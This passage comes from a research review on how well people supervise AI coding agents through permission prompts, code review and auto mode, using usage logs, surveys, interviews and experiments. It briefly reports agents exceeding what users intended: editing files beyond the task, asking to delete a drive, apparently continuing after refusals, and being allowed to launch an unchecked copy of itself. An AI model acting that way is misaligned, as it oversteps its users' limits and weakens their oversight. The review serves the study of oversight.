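Some confirmation devices do not receive the amount or the payee. In its *GBIC statement on the secure display of transaction data*, the German Banking Industry Committee criticizes this limit in FIDO2, a standard for confirming a person's identity with a security key or another device. FIDO2 passes the device only a hash, a string of characters calculated from the payment details. Software can use the hash to check that the details have not changed, but a person cannot read the payee or the amount from it. The committee wants the device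 to receive the full details and show them on a secure display.

Cryptocurrency users face a similar problem. A wallet, the software or device that controls a user's funds, requires a digital signature before moving them. It may show an amount and an address for a simple transfer, but for a more complex transaction it may show only technical data that few people can interpret. People in the industry call approving such data "blind signing".

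In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, a large exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several authorized people to sign transfers from the affected wallet. They signed this one because the attackers had tampered with what they saw, leading them to believe it was a routine transfer between the company's own wallets.

The signers were professionals with an enormous sum at stake, so indifference is unlikely to explain their mistake, though it could explain the results from paid testers. The case also shows the limits of adding more approvers. If three signers would each miss a harmful transaction 30% of the time (an invented figure) and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it in only 2.7% of cases. If all three relied on the same false display, the figure could be close to 30% or even higher, since the display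 may mislead careful signers too. A second approver adds much more protection if they check the transaction with separate software.

Bybit is one case, and it is well known because the approval went wrong. It can't provide a miss rate or show how well ordinary wallet users understand what they sign.

### Which agent requests resemble a payment

Results from banking apply best when the user knew the details of a request before the prompt appeared. This is true of some requests from agents, but for others the user has little or nothing to compare the details with.

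| Request from the agent | What the user can compare it with | What the user may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the plumber $420 | The invoice | Whether the charge is fair |
| Send the report to Maria | The address the user has for her | What the attached file contains |
| Buy suitable headphones for $60 | The user's price limit | Whether the shop is reliable |
| Run `npm test` | The command's name | What the script now does |

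Approving the plumber's bill is almost the same task as approving a bank transfer. A user can catch any error by checking the bill against the invoice, but the experiments suggest that many users won't. Approving the headphones purchase is harder because the agent chose the shop. The user has no earlier record of the payee, and checking the amount won't reveal a bad seller.

A user approving a shell command usually knows the aim, such as fixing a bug, but not what the command should say. They have to predict what the command will do and then decide whether that serves the aim. Even an attentive person may have nothing to compare the command with, so the 21% miss rate for obvious changes to an account number can't be used as an estimate for commands.

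Payments are also easier for software to check. A program with access to the invoice can compare the payee and amount against it without getting tired, and ask the user only when they don't match. The European rule could be adapted into a more limited safeguard for commands. If an approval covered the contents of the test script as well as its name, it would lapse whenever someone changed the script. The developer would then get a new prompt showing the changed line, but would still have to work out what that line does.

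## Records of how people approve in daily use

The experimenters knew which requests were harmful because they had planted them. Companies' records of daily use cover far more decisions, made by people with their own work at stake, but nobody has labeled most of those requests as harmful or safe. The records show how often people approve requests and how often they avoid being asked, but they give only indirect evidence of mistakes.

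### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported in its engineering article on auto mode that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 it put the figure at 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%.

Users may have become less careful, but other things changed too. Auto mode was optional during those months, so some of the people who refused most often may have switched to it and stopped seeing prompts. Newer models may also propose fewer unwanted actions. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure.

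An approval rate says little about care when harmful requests are rare, but it does set a limit. People who refuse 3% of all requests can't have refused more harmful requests than that. If $p$ is the prevalence of harmful requests, the miss rate $m$ must satisfy

$$m \ge 1-\frac{0.03}{p}.$$

If 10% of prompts were harmful, users missed at least 70% of the harmful ones. If 5% were harmful, they missed at least 40%. If 3% or fewer were harmful, users could have caught them all.

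In OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested the automated reviewer in Codex on requests that the company's staff had approved in March 2026. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% include false alarms as well as any harmful requests that the staff had approved and the reviewer caught, so harmful approvals were probably rare. The staff's miss rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that they approved, can't be calculated from this because nobody knows how many harmful requests they refused.

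Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. The difference does show that these users don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan simply because they would prefer another approach, and a plan is easier to change because the work hasn't started. There is much less to disagree with in a command such as `npm test`, so someone who read both with equal care would still reject more plans.

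### People who arrange not to be asked

Many users see few approval prompts because they have turned them off or written rules that automatically approve or deny requests. Anthropic reports three figures, the first for June 2026.

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule by hand to allow some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
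| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Some of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the second kind of rule practically equivalent to allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they cover only users who had written rules, about a quarter of all users had a very broad one. Anthropic says the share is growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

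The 62% is easy to misread because it counts someone who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` the same as someone who turned off every prompt. The 25% counts sessions, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic also does not report how many of those sessions ran on machines where the agent could do little damage and bypassing prompts may therefore be sensible.

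These habits limit what better prompts can achieve. Suppose a share $b$ of harmful actions arises where nobody is asked, and people miss a share $m$ of the rest. The share that goes ahead is

$$b+(1-b)m.$$

If harmful actions were spread evenly over sessions, bypassed sessions alone would make $b$ at least 25%, so a quarter of harmful actions would get through even if reviewers never made a mistake. If reviewers also missed 40% of the harmful actions they saw, as Yan's participants who answered every prompt did, the total would be 55%. Broad rules would raise it further.

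Other companies describe the same habits but publish fewer numbers. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings let the agent start another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. *Agent Sandboxing*, from the company behind the Cursor coding tool, reports that overly broad rules had given agents more permission than desired. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, apparently from Cursor's staff, claims without giving data that most people who use Cursor's list of allowed commands click "Run" every time without thinking of the consequences.

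OpenAI and Cursor give some indication of how often prompts appear. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report that agents in Cursor's sandbox stop 40% less often than those outside it, and that a third of requests on supported platforms use the sandbox. They also write that users stop inspecting approvals carefully as the number grows. Neither company reports the share of prompts that people approve, so Anthropic's 97% approval rate can't be compared with theirs.

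*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough, so at least six reports had both problems. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions that ran the same way without damage.

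### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

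Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action before it runs, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a user who no longer gets approval prompts may still be watching closely, and requiring people to approve every action would add work without necessarily improving safety.

The same data also fit a less reassuring explanation, that users may interrupt more because they have fewer other chances to correct the agent. An agent that stops for every approval gives its user regular chances to refuse or redirect it, so there is less need to interrupt. Without those prompts, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent, so interruptions could rise even if people were correcting it less often overall. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely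 exist anywhere else* emphasizes this less reassuring reading, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often.

Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons is specifically about preventing harm, although some corrections may have prevented it. People seem to interrupt mostly to get the job done properly, so they might never interrupt an agent that quietly reads the wrong files while making good progress.

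Interrupting also works only if the damage can be undone or has not yet happened. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible, based on a model's judgement of individual actions. If that is right, damage can usually be undone, and watching and correcting may be an adequate substitute for approving each step in most coding work. An interruption would come too late in the rare cases where an agent has already messaged a customer or deleted a database.

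Individual users may not change as they gain experience. The data covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. They may have used automatic approval from the start. The rise could come partly from occasional users dropping out of the comparison, just as hurried testers could have made up much of the late group in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that everyone starts with approval prompts by default.

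Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled (again as judged by a model). Intervening less is reasonable if less goes wrong. On the public interface, however, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. That is probably true, but people are then checking least on the tasks where an error may be hardest to spot.

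Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found in *AI Agent Autonomy* that supervision was low in 9% of shorter Claude Code turns and 83% of the longest. This difference is less informative than it seems, because Jellyfish defines a turn as ending when a person gives input, so a turn can become very long only if the person stays away. Jellyfish also can't distinguish users who interrupt from those who add information.

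There is fairly good evidence that experienced users keep steering their agents. But nobody counted the harmful actions that users stopped by steering or at approval prompts, so there is no evidence that steering stops as many.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode by looking for harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

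Serious harm (severity 7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Anthropic reports that manual sessions did worse at every severity level it tested. It does not give the number of sessions, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

Because the percentages refer only to flagged sessions, they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm, and the system flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 sessions in total in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic does not describe what triggers a flag. Auto mode sessions may also contain more actions, in which case comparing sessions would understate auto mode's advantage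 per action.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake is serious. Suppose harm occurs in 11.3% of flagged sessions with high stakes and 1.3% of the others, whichever mode the user picks. If half of the manual sessions and 11% of the auto mode sessions have high stakes, the result is again 6.3% and 2.4%. *(Both sets of figures are invented to show what the selection could do.)*

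The grading is another source of uncertainty, because the grader has to decide whether approving a risky command at a prompt counts as asking for the action. The grader may also have been able to tell from the record which mode the user had chosen. Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human judgement.

Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve. About half of users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says that auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Harm from such commands would still count against manual mode as people use it, but it would not show that people judge prompts badly.

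Auto mode also did better in the experiment with 1,053 testers, where users' choice of mode could not skew the comparison because the software and the testers judged the same commands. This makes it more likely that part of the gap in the flagged sessions is real, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to support a claim that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

Anthropic had earlier compiled another set of harmful actions from daily use, with 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. In each case, either an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Some employees do catch such actions, but the set can't show how many passed unnoticed because it includes only those that somebody noticed.

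### When the same people review agents' code for months

Code review provides a longer record of named individuals making repeated decisions. When an agent finishes a piece of work, it often submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that someone can review before it is added. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from popular public projects between January and July 2025.

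| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. The 14.5-point figure compares the start and end of the record and gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and counted everyone equally, the average approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. This rise of about six points is the better estimate for a typical reviewer. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%.

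Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. They argue that if reviewers had just learned to trust the agents, they would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before. Instead, they commented less. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

Comments are a poor measure of inspection, however, because reviewers write them mainly when they find something to discuss. A person who reads good code closely may approve it in silence. The rise in approvals could by itself account for much of the fall in comments. Suppose approving reviews never contained a comment and all other reviews kept the same average number. The share of other reviews fell from 72.1% to 57.6%, so comments per review would have fallen from 1.01 to

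$$1.01\times\frac{57.6}{72.1}\approx 0.81,$$

which is almost the 0.79 that Yu and colleagues observed. In reality some approvals do come with comments. If they had half as many as other reviews, the same shift would explain a fall of about 8%, leaving more of the decline to other causes.

A September follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habituation a little further. It examined 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last, and comments did not become less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for something specific.

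The follow-up did find that each person's later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict, and it suggests using this difference to monitor habituation. But comments also change when the code under review changes. The classifier for telling later comments from earlier ones had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.74, only slightly better than the 0.71 from always guessing that a comment came from the later half.

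### Earned trust and better agents

Reviewers may also have approved more because they had learned from experience that the agents' code was usually sound, or because the code had improved. All the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that if the agents did get better, more approvals would be the right response.

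Several of the paper's checks narrow the possible explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so easier work is not an obvious explanation. From January to June, approvals of agents' code rose while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, which rules out general leniency among reviewers as the main cause. The difference could still come from trust in agents or from better agents.

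Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of time, and found that approvals were associated with experience. The two are hard to separate in these data because each person's twentieth review necessarily comes later than their tenth, and some people did only ten reviews. Comparing people who started in January with people who started in June would separate them better. If the newcomers in June approved agents' code as readily as the experienced reviewers did, habituation could hardly explain the pattern.

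In other sets of pull requests, changes in the code and in review practices seem to explain acceptance rates better than reviewers getting used to approving. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects accepted a growing share of agents' pull requests for some kinds of work, such as implementing functions and building user interfaces. The share fell for other kinds and stayed fairly stable for jobs such as fixing typos. If reviewers were merely getting used to approving, acceptance should have risen for nearly every kind of work.

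Projects have also become more likely to review agents' code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), over half of agents' pull requests had no review early in the period it studied. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for code written by people. A recorded review can still be careless, however. Projects accepted agents' code faster than human code in every month of the period.

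At most, these records show that people who kept reviewing agents' code in 2025 became somewhat more willing to approve it. Habituation may have contributed, but the data can't separate it from earned trust or better code. Counting the defects later found in approved code would help. If reviewers were approving more because the code was better, the defect rate among approved changes should have stayed level or fallen, while a rise would suggest that they had become less careful.

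Code review also differs from answering a permission prompt in ways that probably matter. The reviewer sees finished work, often hours after the agent submitted it, and can discuss it before it takes effect. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 in the second, though most of that wait may be time in a queue. A permission prompt pauses the user's own task, which they usually want to continue. Even the most experienced reviewers in this study approved only 42% of the time, while users approved 97% of prompts in Claude Code, so a shift of six or 14 points among reviewers can't be used to predict how approvals at a prompt will change.

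## What users say about the approvals they give

Logs record what people approved, but not what they thought they were approving or why they agreed. To learn that, researchers have interviewed and surveyed users and read the complaints users publish when an agent damages their files. These sources don't give a miss rate, because nobody checked which approved requests were harmful.

### Approving without a close look

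Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how often respondents approved each of seven types of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing production settings. 130 respondents (64%) said they often approved at least one type this way.

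That figure counts someone who waves through web access the same as someone who waves through everything. The shares for single types were much lower, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. If these seven habits were independent of each other, the share of people with at least one of them would be no lower than

$$1-(1-0.21)^7\approx 81\%.$$

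The actual share of respondents who reported at least one of these habits was 64%, well below that, so the habits seem to cluster in the same people.

Wu and colleagues treat quick approval as a habit, not necessarily a mistake, because a glance can be enough for a familiar, low-risk action. They did not ask which actions respondents had already allowed through standing rules, so two people who gave the same answer may have been describing very different sets of prompts.

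Salerno and colleagues followed their 18 interviews with a survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people claimed close attention without claiming to read requests carefully. Some may have felt that checking the file name or the command was enough. The share of users who count as careful depends heavily on how researchers word the question.

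### Careful with code, quick with actions

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of them also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from 19 points lower among careful reviewers to 7 points higher. Careful code reviewers may therefore be somewhat more careful with actions too, but the difference could also be due to chance.

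Differences between reviewing code and approving an agent's actions could explain this. A code reviewer looks at a finished change and can come back to it later, while an approver has to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet, usually in the middle of other work. Some effects also never appear in the code, so a later code review won't reveal, for example, that an agent read a password file.

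One reviewing habit did go with more caution. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file side by side or line by line, approved four types of action less freely:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files;
- accessing personal, customer, proprietary or regulated data;
- changing deployment, database or production settings;
- running destructive or privileged commands.

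The effect was moderate. In random pairs of one developer who inspected diffs and one who did not, the non-inspector was more likely than the inspector to be the one who approved more freely, by 25 to 33 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. Another possible explanation is that thorough people both inspect diffs and read prompts, in which case showing everyone a diff would help less.

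Interviews suggest some reasons for light review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers saved time when reviewing finished work by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming summaries for anything odd, and trusting the agent in areas they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code looked right.

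Some of the patterns in the logs make more sense if people carry these shortcuts over to permission prompts. Claude Code users seem to argue over the plan and then click through the commands, and they have a reason to do so if they believe the agent will stick to the plan. Users who think of tests as the safety check also have little reason to stop at a request to run `npm test`.

Developers also tend to watch for problems other than danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The last figure may be lower because such commands are rarer than misunderstandings.

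### Knowing about incidents

Wu and colleagues also asked whether respondents knew of any security or privacy incident involving agents, or of any concerning practice, such as an agent writing passwords directly into code. Of the 147 who knew of one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who did not.

People who use agents more might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, and for how they had been recruited. The odds of approving freely were still 2.76 times as high among developers who knew of a problem as among those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78, 183 respondents). If 43% of developers who didn't know of a problem approved freely, that would mean about 68% of those who did.

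This does not show that awareness makes people careless, because respondents answered both questions at the same time and the order of events is unknown. Developers who approve freely may be more likely to find an exposed password in their own project, which would make them aware of a concerning practice. Wu and colleagues also did not measure workload, type of task or the number of prompts. A developer who faces 100 prompts a day sees more go wrong than one who faces five, and has less time to review each one.

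The gap could also partly reflect how honestly or strictly people describe themselves. Someone who knows what an agent can do may have a stricter idea of "close review" and admit more often to falling short of it. *Evaluating the Information Security Awareness of Smartphone Users* (2019) compared participants' questionnaire answers with their measured behaviour. The less security-aware participants gave more definite answers and reported safer behaviour than the measurements showed. If the 46 developers who knew of no incidents overstated their care in the same way, the true gap is smaller than 27 points.

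The sample also calls for some caution, because Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions. They discarded 251 because the respondent finished in under 13 minutes, which probably removed many careless or automated answers but may have removed some real ones. The association was in the same direction in both recruitment channels, but in one the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

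The result suggests that hearing about accidents is not enough to make people read prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving six of the seven types of action more freely than other developers.

### How people picture the agent

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Unlike survey respondents, who have to pick an answer, interviewees can explain what they mean by "understand".

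Interviewees mainly understood what they could see, such as changed files, logs and results. They were less sure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission or where their data went. One said it was impossible to tell what instructions an agent's sub-agents were using. Another knew the basics of machine learning but did not know what the coding tool was doing in the background.

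In the survey, 62.6% of respondents also said they sometimes questioned whether agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 of the 115 respondents must therefore have reported both full understanding and this doubt. Both answers can be true if people mean that they understand the results but can't verify the steps.

People's sense that they understand or control an agent is poor evidence that they will catch its errors. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three permission designs, and people who trusted the compromised agents in HAT-Lab noticed only 7% of the attacks.

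### What a yes or a no covers

Several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found that a permission covered more than they intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions. The users had thought of the permission as limited to the task, but the software limited the first agent only to the workspace and did not limit the second at all.

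*Don't ask again* can widen a permission in the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt shows a short script and has an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. A user who accepts is probably thinking of that word, but the same command can edit any file the agent can reach.

The effect of a refusal can also be unclear to users. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission, and refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found a legitimate alternative, since agents normally look for another route after a refusal, but the interviewee could not tell which had happened.

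A user's refusal can be ambiguous. Refusing to let an agent read a password file could mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password". Most prompts record only the narrower meaning, so a user who intends the broader one may believe they have stopped a task that is still under way. An error count based only on approvals would miss this problem because the user correctly refused.

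### Scope, risk and reversibility

Salerno and colleagues asked which requests people were more or less willing to grant. The percentages are shares of the 107 respondents.

| Answer | Condition or type of request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More willing | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More willing | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More willing | Clearly limited scope | 81.3% |
| Less willing | Deleting files | 69.2% |
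| Less willing | Action does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Never | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Never | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Never | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |

At least 64 people both favoured read-only access and said they would never share sensitive data. These two answers conflict when an agent asks to display a password file, which is a read-only request for sensitive data. Whether people refuse it depends on which feature they notice first. Players of the browser game described earlier missed about a third of the requests to read files outside the task, which suggests that many people see such requests as harmless.

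Interviewees worried about reversibility mainly when an agent wanted to delete something. One recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer, even though it was working in a confined environment. This person kept backups and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. Reading can also do irreversible damage if it leads to a leaked password, and backups do not help with that.

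Interviewees also paid more attention to unexpected requests and to requests to write, to delete or to raise the agent's privileges. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked the latter more carefully. These are sensible ways to save effort, but users who rely on them can miss familiar requests with unusual effects, such as the altered test script, because nothing in the prompt would trigger the extra check.

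### Time, familiarity and fatigue

In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because people may not notice or admit the change.

Interviewees gave different explanations. One stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, and another said there were too many to go through. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A fourth had three hours to deliver some work, so they had the agent generate it, checked that it worked and shipped it without reading it. In the survey, 31.8% said they became less involved once an agent had proved reliable.

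These accounts resemble habituation, fatigue, a judgement that checking isn't worth the time, and reliance on automation that usually works. They suggest that there is more than one cause, and that the cause differs between people. But interviewees can't observe their own attention very well. Someone who says familiar prompts no longer worry them could be describing habituation or justified trust, and may not know which.

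Even so, the deadline story gives a reason for the approvals that a log would not record. Software that learns from past choices could take a series of logged approvals for a preference. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, since the person may only have been in a hurry.

### Complaints about damaged files

People who publish a complaint usually describe a particular failure, so their accounts are more concrete than survey answers. The 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents. Most (205) are issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a flaw without showing any damage.

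The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. They traced causes to the model in 168 reports, to the surrounding software in 218 and to the user's review in 105, with some reports having several causes. Typically the model proposes something wrong, the software fails to block it and the user doesn't stop it.

Of the 105, the researchers coded 80 as automatic approval and 31 as uninformative prompts, again with some overlap. The two problems need different remedies, because a clearer prompt can help users who have turned prompts off only if it leads them to turn prompts back on. The paper attributes automatic approval to "decision fatigue", but the reason it gives, that users would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session, fits Herley's argument about the effort of checking at least as well.

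One of the uninformative prompts was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, names a script without showing what the script will do. Other prompts showed long one-line commands that were hard to interpret. In these cases the user looked at the prompt, but it didn't show what would happen.

Published complaints don't represent all use, because people are more likely to report a wiped disk than a near miss and can't report harm they never notice. Users noticed the problem immediately in 83% of the reports that show when they noticed it, but this figure probably reflects what people report more than how visible agents' mistakes are.

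Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts bypassed. The similarity between these figures doesn't show that bypassing prompts adds almost no risk, because the reports cover other products, an earlier period and flaws that harmed nobody, and some authors may not have mentioned their settings.

### What people say and what they do

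Developers describe themselves as cautious. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 60% said they blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Claude Code's logs seem to show the opposite. Users approve at least 93% of prompts and often arrange not to be prompted.

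The survey and the logs contradict each other less than they appear to. Even careful readers approve nearly everything when harmful requests are rare, and a few heavy users could account for many of the sessions without prompts. The survey and the logs also cover different people, so comparing their percentages can't show whether anyone misdescribed their own behaviour.

Studies that record both what people say and what the same people do are more useful here. In *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), 55 IT professionals said that how long ago a website's certificate had expired affected their trust in it, but only 36 (65%) had inspected the certificate. Similarly, Yan's participants with their own rules approved types of overreach they had just ruled out. In both studies, between a third and a half of the statements didn't match what people did minutes before or after.

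Stated principles can also differ from reported habits. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that accountability for a task predicted whether they would accept AI acting on it. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in practice. The type of activity explained only 2% of the variation, while differences between developers explained 28%. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more than the stakes of each task. However, the two surveys had different respondents, and type of activity is only a rough measure of accountability.

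Self-reports are therefore unreliable evidence of how often people check prompts, but they are better evidence of what people find confusing. The interviewee whose agent kept working after several refusals had little reason to invent the confusion, and a log would have recorded only the refusals and the other commands that followed.

### What people wanted to know

When Salerno and colleagues asked respondents what would help, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions, and 45.8% wanted to see which files and other resources the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system that showed where the agent had been.

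Wu and colleagues asked an open question about what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work. About a third asked to see what the agent was doing and why, a third wanted firmer limits, and 19% wanted mistakes to be easier to contain or undo.

People don't always use such information when they have it. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, and 42.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues loved having the agent's reasoning available but did not read through it. People would probably skip longer explanations too. A short list of the files an action will change, shown before the user answers, is closer to what people asked for and quicker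 to read.

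## Experiments on consent notices, app permissions and security warnings

Researchers were testing how people respond to cookie notices, app requests for microphone access, and browser warnings about dangerous pages long before anyone used coding agents. Some experiments had tens of thousands of participants, and most changed one feature of the request at a time, so they are better evidence about which remedies work than most studies of agents.

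Experiments on cookie notices are worse evidence on error rates, because someone who accepts cookies may not mind them. Cookie notices also differ from agents' requests in that a visitor usually answers a site's notice once and wants to dismiss it, whereas an agent may ask dozens of times a day about actions its user wants done.

### Requests that look like licence agreements

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that varied details such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. This suggests that people carry over a habit from licence agreements, which most have learned to click through because they can't install a program if they refuse.

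Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary lowered the rate of consent. Böhme and Köpsell think politeness does make people slightly more willing to agree, as social psychology had suggested, but that a stronger tendency to answer by rule of thumb outweighs this effect. The participants used a privacy tool and so probably cared more than most people about their data, which makes their readiness to accept more striking. Consenting wasn't a mistake in itself, so a miss rate can't be calculated from the experiment.

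*The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) examines how people who have got used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings that look like them.

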